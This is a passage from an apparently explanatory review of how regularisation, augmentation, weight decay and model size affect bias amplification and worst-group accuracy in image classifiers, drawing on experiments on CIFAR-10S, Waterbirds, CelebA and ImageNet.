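Weight standardisation, the third technique, rescales the parameters that feed each output channel so that every channel's parameters have the same mean and spread. *Micro-Batch Training with Batch-Channel Normalization and Weight Standardization* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that this smooths the loss, so its slope changes less abruptly as the parameters change.

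The fourth technique makes 16 altered copies of each picture and averages their gradients (the directions in which each copy would push the parameters) before updating the network. De and colleagues used random crops and mirror images, which don't alter colour. All 16 copies of a grey truck are therefore grey, so this kind of augmentation gives the network no reason to ignore colour.

Parameter averaging keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses the average as the final model:

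new average = d × old average + (1 − d) × current parameters

with d slightly below 1. Averaging cancels some of the random movement from step to step, which helps most when training is unsteady. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that it raised test accuracy from 78.1% to 86.4%.

The last technique, sharpness-aware training, looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Write w for the parameters, g(w) for the gradient of the loss and η for the step size. Each update has two parts:

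w′ = w + ρ × g(w) / (length of g(w))

w ← w − η × g(w′)

The program first moves the parameters a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. Hassanpour and colleagues set ρ to 0.05 on CIFAR-10S. In private training they used a variant that reuses a gradient from the previous step, because computing two gradients would use twice the privacy budget.

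These methods help a network both fit its training images and generalise to new ones. When De and colleagues added the first five to a private classifier, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 79.7% on unseen images and from 51.2% to 81.5% on the training images. They left out weight decay and dropout, which had lowered both accuracies. We can therefore learn little from the experiment by Hassanpour and colleagues about regularisation in the sense of limiting how closely a network fits its training data.

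The CIFAR-10S experiments used a 16-layer Wide ResNet, a standard design with extra channels in each layer, trained from random starting values. The CIFAR-100S experiments used a 28-layer version pretrained on ImageNet. The figures are medians of five runs, and the ordinary runs used early stopping.

### The skew score after each step

On the skew score, 0 means no skew and 0.5 is the maximum.

| Techniques so far | CIFAR-10S accuracy, colour / grey | CIFAR-10S score | CIFAR-10S score, private | CIFAR-100S score | CIFAR-100S score, private |
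|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 67.3% / 65.8% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| + group normalisation | 66.6% / 66.8% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| + tuned batch size | 69.5% / 67.1% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| + weight standardisation | 71.7% / 69.5% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| + 16 augmentations per picture | 75.4% / 72.9% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| + parameter averaging | 84.7% / 82.4% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
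| + sharpness-aware training | 86.8% / 85.1% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

In the private models, accuracy on colour pictures rose from 53.8% to 65.4% on CIFAR-10S and from 19.4% to 37.2% on CIFAR-100S. The ordinary CIFAR-100S model went from 57.9% to 72.1%. (The paper's prose gives 0.27 as the final score of that ordinary model, but two of its tables have 0.21.)

The scores never fell in any of the four series, so the overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. For CIFAR-10S, the absolute increase of 0.08 is a better summary than the "ninefold" ratio, because the baseline of 0.01 is rounded. It could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which puts the true factor anywhere from about 6 to 19. The baseline is also close to what chance alone produces. If a classifier with no consistent preference gave a fifth of the pictures a different label in grey than in colour, it would score about 0.004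 on CIFAR-10S and about 0.013 on CIFAR-100S, where each class has fewer test pictures.

The skew also reduced the accuracy gains from the techniques, especially in private training. On the original CIFAR-10, the six techniques together raised the private model's accuracy by 31.6 points, from 49.5% to 81.1%. On colour pictures from the skewed version, they raised it by only 11.6 points. In ordinary training, the gain fell only slightly, from 21.2 points to 19.5.

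Hassanpour and colleagues also trained private models on a milder version in which each class had 75% of its pictures in one colouring and 25% in the other. At all four privacy levels tested, these models were more accurate and had lower skew scores than those trained on the 95/5 version. Some reduction in skew is expected, since a classifier that only copied the skew of its data would score 0.25 on the milder version and 0.45 on the 95/5 version. The comparison varied only the data and the level of privacy, so it doesn't show whether adding techniques would amplify a mild bias as much as a strong one.

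### Equal accuracy, unequal mistakes

The gap between the CIFAR-10S classifier's accuracy on colour and grey pictures hardly changed as techniques were added, although more bias might be expected to widen it. It was 1.5 points at the start and 1.7 at the end, and it never exceeded 0.3 in the private models. The invented figures below show how the score can grow while this gap stays small. They are chosen to resemble the ordinary CIFAR-10S results and assume 1,000 test photographs, 500 from the mostly-colour classes and 500 from the mostly-grey ones, each shown once in colour and once in grey.

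| Model | Test copies | Given a mostly-colour label | Given a mostly-grey label | Correct, mostly-colour classes | Correct, mostly-grey classes | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Colour | 510 | 490 | 335 | 325 | 660 |
| Baseline | Grey | 490 | 510 | 325 | 335 | 660 |
| All techniques | Colour | 590 | 410 | 475 | 385 | 860 |
| All techniques | Grey | 410 | 590 | 385 | 475 | 860 |

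The baseline scores 510/1,000 − 0.5 = 0.01 and the final model scores 0.09. Each model is equally accurate on colour and grey copies because its mistakes are symmetric.

The techniques help more with familiar pictures, whose colouring was the usual one for their class in training, than with unfamiliar ones. In the example, accuracy rises from 67% to 95% on familiar pictures and from 65% to 77% on unfamiliar ones, so the gap grows from 2 points to 18. Hassanpour and colleagues suggest that the techniques may improve predictions for well-represented groups while widening the accuracy gap. That explanation fits their results if the groups are combinations of colouring and class, but not if they are colour and grey pictures, which are equally common and classified equally accurately.

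The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the real models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. It assumes that predictions for each class skew toward the colouring that was more common in its training pictures, that the classes receive similar numbers of predictions, and that confusions among the five classes of the same type are equally common for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Accuracy is then the overall accuracy plus the score for familiar pictures, and minus the score for unfamiliar ones. For the private CIFAR-10S model, the techniques would have raised accuracy on familiar pictures from about 58% to 80% and left accuracy on unfamiliar ones at about 50%.

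The techniques very probably improved the ordinary model's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures as a whole. The model got 13.2% of the colour test pictures wrong. Even if all those mistakes fell on the mostly-grey classes, its accuracy on those classes in colour would be 73.6%, whereas the baseline averaged 67.3% on all colour pictures. The corresponding figures for grey pictures are 70.2% and 65.8%. The techniques could have reduced accuracy on unfamiliar pictures as a whole only if the baseline had been much more accurate on them than on familiar ones. Individual classes may still have lost accuracy. The ordinary model therefore very probably meets the no-harm standard of Tan and colleagues, although its predictions depend more on colour than the baseline's did.

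### Had the baseline learned the colour cue?

A classifier can score near zero because it has learned to ignore colour, or because it has learned too little for colour to matter. The CIFAR-10S baseline seems to have learned too little. Its accuracy was only about 4 points higher on the training pictures than on held-back ones, so it was underfitting. On the original CIFAR-10 it reached 71.1%, whereas De and colleagues note that the same network design exceeds 94% with standard training. With all six techniques it reached 92.3%, still below that.

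Wang and colleagues' ordinary classifier is a more realistic starting point. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10S for 200 passes through the data, which brought the training loss to zero. It averaged 88.5% accuracy, with a skew score of 0.074. Hassanpour and colleagues' final model, at about 86% and 0.09, is close to this normally trained classifier on both measures. Much of the rise in skew score from 0.01 may simply occur whenever a network goes from poor to competent on these data.

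The results for single techniques fit this explanation. When Hassanpour and colleagues added each technique to the ordinary baseline by itself, the scores rose with accuracy. Group normalisation gave the smallest gain in accuracy, to 66.7%, with a score of 0.03. Parameter averaging gave the largest, to 73.8%, with a score of 0.05. The other four techniques had accuracies between these, and none had a lower score than a less accurate technique. If the score depends on how much the network has learned, anything that helps it learn more would raise the score, including longer training without any of these techniques.

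Wang and colleagues' classifier does not settle the question, because its score might result from techniques already used in training. These included weight decay, random crops and mirror images, and a ResNet-18 normally has batch normalisation too. A competent classifier trained without these techniques would be a better comparison. The closest in their paper is a variant that repeats the rare combinations more often in training. Without augmentation, its accuracy fell from 89.1% to 79.2%, but they report a skew score only for the version with augmentation.

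Low accuracy doesn't always go with a low skew score, either. In *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on only 2,500 pictures, 5% of the CIFAR-10S training set. It got 41.0% of the colour test pictures right and had a skew score of 0.349. When they turned all the training pictures grey, the same network reached 65.6%, so the colour cue accounted for much of the failure. Hassanpour and colleagues' baseline failed for a different reason, because it had 20 times as much data and had not fitted it. A network can fit 2,500 pictures easily and still have seen very few of the rare combinations, about 12 per class.

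CIFAR-100S provides the best evidence that the techniques amplify an existing bias. Its baseline scored 0.11, well above chance, so colour was already affecting its predictions, and the techniques raised the score to 0.21. However, that baseline was also weak, reaching 67.6% on the original CIFAR-100, compared with 91.1% after all six techniques.

Later work started from a stronger classifier and found no amplification. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, trained a network on CIFAR-10S to 89.1% accuracy on colour pictures and 88.0% on grey ones, with a score of 0.07. They then combined its predictions with those of earlier versions saved during the same run, a method related to parameter averaging. Accuracy on colour pictures rose to 89.9%, while accuracy on grey pictures and the score stayed about the same. They repeated the test on a version of the dataset in which half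 the classes consisted mostly of pictures reduced to 8 × 8 pixels instead of grey ones. The method added about a percentage point of accuracy on both kinds of picture, and the score went from 0.22 to 0.21. The small gains make this a mild test, because a technique that barely changes the predictions cannot change their skew much.

Mazumder and colleagues got a far larger gain, and the bias fell sharply. They added two general methods for improving accuracy to the network trained on 2,500 pictures. The first trains the network to represent two altered copies of a picture in similar ways, and the second trains a new copy of the network to match the outputs of an already trained one. Accuracy on colour pictures rose from 41.0% to 53.3%, while the bias score fell from 0.349 to 0.076. The choice of alterations may explain part of the drop, because the first method commonly changes colours at random,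 and learning to treat a picture and its recoloured copy alike makes colour less useful as a cue. De and colleagues' recipe used crops and mirror images, which don't discourage the network from relying on colour.

### What a fixed sequence can attribute

Hassanpour and colleagues conclude that weight standardisation and the 16 augmentations amplified bias most in ordinary training on CIFAR-10S, and that parameter averaging amplified it most in private training. They base this on how much bias increased as each technique was added in sequence. The table compares those increases with the effect of each technique alone.

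| Change in CIFAR-10S score | Ordinary, in sequence | Ordinary, alone | Private, in sequence | Private, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Tuned batch size | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Weight standardisation | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 16 augmentations per picture | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Parameter averaging | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
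| Sharpness-aware training | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Sum | +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.11 | +0.10 |

The techniques rank differently when tested alone than when added in sequence. In ordinary training, parameter averaging had the largest effect alone but one of the smallest as the fifth addition. In private training, it added very little alone but the most in sequence. The step-by-step figures measure what each technique contributes on top of those already added, so a different order could have given different figures. Hassanpour and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one order and did not test other combinations, such as the first two techniques with the last.

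In ordinary training, the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect, so the techniques' effects overlap. This would be expected if all the techniques helped the network fit its training data by using colour. In private training, the sum of the separate effects nearly equals the joint effect. Rounding makes differences of 0.01 uncertain, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores varied across its five runs. Stern and colleagues report a standard error of 0.001 for their network on CIFAR-10S, which suggests that differences of 0.02 or more are probably real, although a less thoroughly trained network may vary more.

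Some evidence on sharpness-aware training points the other way. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue that it slows the learning of features a network already knows well, which helps the network learn harder ones. They tested this on four datasets in which two features often occur together, such as hair colour and gender in celebrity portraits. After training, they fitted a new final layer on balanced data to see how well it could recover each feature from what the network had learned. On the portraits, compared with standard training, sharpness-aware training reduced the error for gender, the harder feature, from 20.9% to 15.1%, and the error for hair colour from 10.9% to 8.7%.

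Hassanpour and colleagues found that the same technique, added alone to their ordinary baseline, raised the skew score from 0.01 to 0.04. This score depends on how a network's original final layer uses its features, whereas Springer and colleagues measured which features the network makes available to a new final layer. A network can represent a truck's shape better than before while colour still influences the label, because colour remains a good predictor in the skewed training data.

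## Varying weight decay and model size on data with a known shortcut

Hassanpour and colleagues added their techniques in a fixed order to a classifier that had barely learned its task. Other researchers started from competent classifiers and changed one setting at a time, using images with a known shortcut, a spurious cue that is easy to learn. In one experiment, bias amplification was lowest with somewhat more weight decay than was best for accuracy. In another, very strong weight decay cut accuracy on the worst-off group from 60% to 21%, but with a different training objective, the same weight decay raised it from 77% to 85%.

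### Depth, width and weight decay under ordinary training

Hall and colleagues turned CIFAR-100 into a yes-or-no task by calling a random half of its classes positive and the rest negative. They then inverted the colours of positive pictures at a rate of ½ − ε and of negative ones at a rate of ½ + ε. With ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion alone predicts the label correctly 80% of the time. A separate network detected inversion with 96% accuracy, so the cue is also easy to pick up. The test pictures have the same link between inversion and label, so relying on inversion can raise test accuracy, whereas it lowers accuracy on the balanced test set of CIFAR-10S.

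The base network had 110 layers, 16 channels in its first layer and a weight decay of λ = 0.0001. In three separate sweeps, the researchers varied the depth from 8 to 110 layers, the width from 4 to 64 channels, and λ from 0.00001 to 0.01. They averaged each result over 20 networks. Amplification followed a V in every sweep: it was lowest at an intermediate setting and rose when the network had either less or more capacity to fit the data. (Stronger weight decay means less capacity.)

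Hall and colleagues suggest a different reason for each side of the V. A low-capacity network has to rely on whatever is easiest to extract, here inversion. A high-capacity network can extract both the object and the inversion, and using both makes its predictions more confident, which lowers the training loss. In line with this, amplification and overconfidence rose together in the higher-capacity networks, though the overall relation between them was weak.

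Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate networks in those sweeps were not the least biased. In the weight-decay sweep, accuracy was highest at λ = 0.00019 and amplification was lowest at λ = 0.00052, so tuning only for accuracy would have regularised too little to minimise amplification. The difference between the two values may be smaller than it looks, however, because they appear to be neighbours on a grid of eight values, each about 2.7 times the one before.

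The researchers also tracked amplification in 50 networks during training, with ε = 0.3. It was much stronger in the early passes than at the end, so stopping very early would have produced a much more biased classifier. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures whose inversion matched their label, while accuracy on the exceptions started very low and climbed slowly. Amplification fell as the networks learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly each time the step size dropped.

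This pattern depended on the group being easier to recognise than the class. When Hall and colleagues swapped the two, making inversion the class and the object the group, the networks dampened the bias early in training. In another test, they blended pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, using one picture to set the class and the other to set the group. The networks dampened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when that picture clearly dominated. Results for an obvious cue like inversion may therefore overstate how much networks amplify bias when the cue is subtle.

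### The same penalty under two training objectives

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used datasets with much rarer exceptions to the shortcut. They built one, called Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In training, waterbirds mostly appear in front of an ocean or lake and landbirds in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The second task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA portraits, where 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Each combination of label and cue is a group, so each dataset has four groups.

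The researchers compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises

the largest of the groups' average losses

instead of the average over all images. The training program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and scales each update by the weight of the image's group. Group DRO needs to know the group of every training image, but the finished classifier doesn't need this information.

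They used both objectives to fine-tune ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. The standard weight decay was λ = 0.0001, and the strong one was λ = 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. These were the accuracies on test images:

| Objective | Regularisation | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard weight decay | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
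| Ordinary | Strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary | Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO | Standard weight decay | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | Strong weight decay | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | Early stopping | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Under ordinary training, strong weight decay and early stopping both lowered worst-group accuracy. With early stopping, it fell to 6.7% on Waterbirds, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the network classified images almost entirely by their background. This is consistent with the strong bias amplification that Hall and colleagues found early in training.

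Under ordinary training, strong weight decay on CelebA was the only case in which regularisation raised average accuracy while lowering worst-group accuracy. The average rose by 1 point and the worst group lost 3.3 points. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points for a similar CelebA result, so the loss could be due to chance. The 39-point loss on Waterbirds is far too large to be due to chance, but average accuracy fell there too, so an engineer choosing between the standard and strong penalties by average accuracy would have kept the standard one.

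The objective makes little difference to a network that can fit every training image. At the standard penalty, all the networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in their worst group correctly. When every image has a loss near zero, the overall average and the worst group's average are both near zero, so a solution that is good for one objective is good for the other. The errors appear only on new images. The network had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise other waterbirds on land reliably. (Group DRO still did 17 points better than ordinary training on Waterbirds at the standard penalty, so the two objectives were not quite equivalent in practice.)

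A strong penalty makes a perfect fit impossible, and the objective then determines which images the network gets wrong. Suppose 5% of the images contradict the background cue and the penalty leaves two possible networks. One uses the background and has a loss of 2.0 on those 5% and 0.1 on the other 95%. The other uses the bird's shape and has a loss of 0.3 on both groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is 0.195 for the background network and 0.3 for the shape network, so it favours the background network. Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss, which is 2.0 for the background network and 0.3 for the shape network, so it favours the shape network.

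The training accuracies show this. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's success carried over to new images. Accuracy still dropped more from training to test in small groups, by 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they tuned. With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

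To check whether ordinary training could work with a different amount of weight decay, the researchers searched over a grid of weight decay strengths and training lengths, using worst-group accuracy on held-out images to decide when to stop. Ordinary training reached only 63.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 47.8% in CelebA, while group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

Later work confirms that group DRO benefits from strong weight decay. In *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026), raising weight decay from standard to strong increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 42.0% to 85.4% on CelebA and from 76.5% to 84.2% on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell by about 1 point on each. Strong weight decay is not the only way to protect the worst group, since the paper's own training algorithm reached 86.1%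 on CelebA and 83.6% on Waterbirds with standard weight decay. However, its average accuracy was about 4 points below group DRO's on CelebA and 7 points below it on Waterbirds. In a language task, *STaR-DRO* (2026) combined a related objective with stronger regularisation, and the gap between the best and worst groups' losses shrank from about 0.12 to 0.08.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO produced fairly consistent gains across datasets. On one artificial dataset, however, it corrected about half of the minority examples that the original model had misclassified but lowered accuracy on the majority groups.

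### Larger models and memorised exceptions

If weak regularisation lets a network memorise the exceptions, a larger network might memorise them too. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by making models larger than needed to fit every training example. They used a reweighted objective, which divides each image's loss by its group's share of the data so that all groups count equally.

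On CelebA, the width of a 10-layer network ranged from 1 to 96. The narrowest network classified 74.4% of the worst group correctly, while networks wide enough to fit every training image classified less than 40% correctly. On Waterbirds, the model was a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 combinations and was at most 57.6% once the classifier fitted every training image. Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets.

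These losses occurred under the reweighted objective. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy rose to over 95% on both. The study therefore shows that enlarging a model can remove the benefit of reweighting, but not that enlarging an ordinary classifier makes it worse for the minority.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the loss by counting how many examples a model has to memorise. In one of their simulations, 10% of the 3,000 training examples contradict the shortcut. The shortcut feature is almost free of noise, while the true feature is noisy enough, at the level they chose, to point to the wrong label for about 16% of examples. To fit every example, a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that uses the true feature has to memorise about 480 examples from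 all groups. Memorising takes large parameters, and training tends towards the solution with the smallest parameters that fits the data, so the model ends up using the shortcut. If half of the examples contradicted the shortcut, using it would mean memorising 1,500 of them, more than using the true feature would require. In the simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group when 10% of the examples were exceptions and better when half were.

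A theorem supports this account for linear classifiers. Under its conditions, a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a model that cannot memorise can keep its error on that group below a quarter. The conditions are extreme, because the exceptions may make up at most one example in 2,001, whereas the smallest Waterbirds group makes up about one in 86. The proof also assumes that training converges to the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained the final layers of networks on four standard datasets and found that training approached this solution extremely slowly. The size of the margin was also a poor guide to accuracy on the groups.

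Two other studies support the memorisation part of the explanation. In a simulation in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), models that could not memorise individual examples learned the shortcut first and then switched to the true feature, because exceptions to the shortcut kept the loss high. Models that could memorise removed that loss by memorising the exceptions, and kept using the shortcut. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the memorisation of minority examples to a small set of units that had little influence on majority examples. Feldman's argument that rare examples need memorising still applies where memorising one example helps with others like it, but here the model memorises noise specific to a single picture.

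As expected, more regularisation helped large reweighted models. With λ = 0.1, their worst-group accuracy was much higher than with a weak penalty or none, though their average accuracy was somewhat lower. Models trained in the ordinary way did poorly on the worst group at every penalty strength tried, from one billionth to 100. Sagawa and colleagues also discarded images at random until all the groups were the same size. This left 3.4% of the CelebA data, but large networks trained on it classified 84.9% of the worst group correctly, and increasing the model's size now helped.

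Tests of larger models under ordinary training have been more favourable. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the depth and width of several designs and found that increasing size did not worsen performance on the worst group in any of them. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. On CelebA, size made little difference.

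LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the benefit of a larger model depends on the method used to balance the classes. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Larger models generally did better on the worst group with a suitable balancing method, but otherwise size made no difference or did harm. Discarding images from the larger class helped on CelebA, where it keeps all the blond men, but hurt on Waterbirds because it removes some of the few landbirds on water.

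Balancing the classes by showing images from the smaller class more often caused worst-group accuracy on CelebA to collapse as training went on, probably because the network saw the same few blond men so often that it overfitted to them. Well-timed early stopping appeared to reduce the drop. Early stopping can therefore help the worst group when the objective already gives its images extra weight, although it hurt that group in Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary training.

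### Why the results differ

Differences in penalty strength explain much of the apparent conflict. Hall and colleagues found the least amplification at λ ≈ 0.0005 and tested values only up to 0.01. The strong penalties in the group DRO study were about 200 and 2,000 times the value that minimised amplification. The numbers are only roughly comparable because the effect of λ also depends on the step size and the length of training, but penalties that strong should fall on the high-regularisation side of the V, where amplification rises.

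Pictures that contradicted the cue were also much more common in Hall and colleagues' data. They made up 10% to 30% of the data in the plotted sweeps, whereas the smallest groups in Waterbirds and CelebA each make up about 1% of the images. Ignoring 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images raises the average loss very little, but ignoring a fifth of the data raises it a great deal, so even ordinary training has to teach the model something about the objects.

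Theory suggests that the direction Hall and colleagues found does not always hold. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied ridge regression on data with a true feature and a spurious feature correlated with it. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by how strongly the model's predictions still covary with the labels after the true feature is replaced with an unrelated one. With plenty of data and no penalty, this reliance is close to zero. As the penalty λ grows, reliance rises, then falls once the penalty has shrunk all the weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, the λ with the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising, so regularising slightly more than that would increase the use of the shortcut.

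A calculation with two features shows why. Suppose the label equals the true feature, the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and both have a variance of 1. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives these weights:

| λ | Weight on the true feature | Weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The penalty applies to squared weights, so splitting a weight between two correlated features gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. Unlike this model, a large network can depend on the shortcut even without a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli saw this in a two-layer network, and they show that in a simplified model of such networks, having many more parameters than examples has the same effect as an additional penalty. In Subramonian and colleagues' equations, the minority's error can peak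 at particular model sizes, and in some settings a gap in error between groups remains however large the model becomes.

Some regularisers help the minority even when training has no information about groups. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalises the size of the features a network computes instead of the size of its parameters. On CelebA, accuracy for both blond groups rose steadily with the strength of this penalty and eventually exceeded the average accuracy. Too strong a penalty, however, would overwhelm the classification loss.

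Weight decay can also have a large effect when training includes information about the shortcut. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods that use masks to mark which parts of an image the network should ignore. For several of these methods, worst-group accuracy on a dataset with a planted shortcut depended heavily on weight decay and hardly at all on how many images had masks. If researchers compare such methods without tuning weight decay separately for each, they could credit the masks with an improvement that came from weight decay.

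## Accuracy class by class as augmentation and weight decay get stronger

Unlike Waterbirds and the colour-skewed photographs, ImageNet has no planted shortcut. But it has 1,000 classes, so researchers can strengthen a technique step by step and see which classes lose accuracy while the average rises. Some classes do lose accuracy, but a good part of the reported loss disappears when researchers count every correct label for a photograph as right. Much of the rest comes from similar classes that cropping makes harder to tell apart.

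### The crop sweep on ImageNet

Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with mirror images and random resized crops. They varied only the minimum crop size, from 100% of the image (no cropping) down to the usual 8%, and trained 20 networks at each value. With a minimum of 8%, each crop covers a random share between 8% and 100% of the image, so training still includes some nearly whole pictures. As the minimum fell, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" dropped from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

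To check that such losses were not luck, the researchers compared the accuracies with and without cropping in every class. They used Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of results to vary by different amounts. In the preprint, Balestriero and colleagues report that cropping lowered accuracy in 4.4% of classes at 95% confidence and in 2.1% at 99% confidence. (The published version gives 4.5% and 2.6%.)

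The 4.4% figure is probably not due to chance alone, even though a test at 95% confidence can raise false alarms up to 5% of the time. False alarms would reach that rate only if cropping made no difference to any class. Cropping helps most classes, so a false loss in them is very unlikely. At 99% confidence, the share of classes with losses was twice what chance alone would produce.

The test accounts for chance variation in training but not in the choice of test photographs. All the networks were tested on the same 50 photographs per ImageNet class, so the fall for barn spiders means that they classified about 23 correctly instead of 34. When researchers pick out one class from 1,000 because its accuracy fell sharply, part of the fall probably comes from the particular photographs in the test. Accuracy on barn spiders in general may well have fallen less.

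Balestriero and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy they lost by using the same setting for every class. With a minimum crop of 8%, average accuracy was 77.14%, and the best single setting, 10%, gave 77.29%. If each class had the accuracy it reached at its own best setting, the average would be 79.37%. Some of that two-point gain comes from noise, because taking the highest of several noisy results for each of 1,000 classes raises the average even when the setting makes no difference.

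### Weight decay and transfer to other tasks

When Balestriero and colleagues varied weight decay on ResNet-50, with mirror images as the only augmentation, some classes gained accuracy and others lost it, even though weight decay doesn't alter the pictures as cropping does. They saw the same pattern with dropout. The table shows the share of classes in which the significance test found a loss. ViT-small is a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how to relate them. The others are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters.

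| Network | Technique | Classes with a loss, 95% confidence | Classes with a loss, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cropping | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| ViT-small | Cropping | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | Cropping | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Weight decay | 30.3% | 15.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Weight decay | 17.1% | 3.3% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | Weight decay | 78.8% | 63.9% |

The larger numbers for weight decay do not make it the less fair technique. If 79% of classes lose accuracy, the average has probably fallen too, and an engineer who tunes for average accuracy would reject that setting. The ResNet-50 result is more worrying because gains in the other 70% of classes could keep the average up while 30% lose accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues point out that the test also does not detect techniques that widen the gap between classes without harming any of them.

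In the ridge regression example, weight decay hurt the minority because its feature was active in few training examples. Class size can't be the main reason in the sweep, since about 900 of the 1,000 classes have exactly 1,300 training pictures each. A class may still depend on visual features that are rare across the dataset, but the sweep did not test this.

The uneven effects can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks they had trained on ImageNet with different crop settings, froze them, and trained only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in 10,000 classes. For one class, adding cropping to the ImageNet training reduced accuracy on iNaturalist from 70% to 30%. This is an extreme case among many classes, so we can't infer from it how often such losses occur. Many engineers download a pretrained network chosen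 by its average accuracy on ImageNet, and they may get one that is unusually bad at the classes they need because of the augmentation used to train it.

### Photographs with more than one correct label

A team that included Balestriero later examined where the losses came from (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*). Their abstract reports accuracy losses of up to 20% on individual ImageNet classes. But ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even when it shows several objects or when two labels mean nearly the same thing, so a network that gives the other correct label is marked wrong.

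Beyer and colleagues published better labels for the test photographs in 2020. They used large vision models to suggest labels, which people then checked, so a photograph could have several. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50 networks at each of ten crop strengths and scored them twice, once against the original label and once counting any of the accepted labels as correct. They defined a class's accuracy loss as its accuracy at its own best crop strength minus its accuracy at the standard minimum of 8%.

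Under the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy, compared with 37 when the scoring accepted multiple labels. No class lost more than 11 points under the multi-label scoring. The 50 classes with the largest losses under the original labels lost 5 points on average, but only 1 point under the multi-label scoring.

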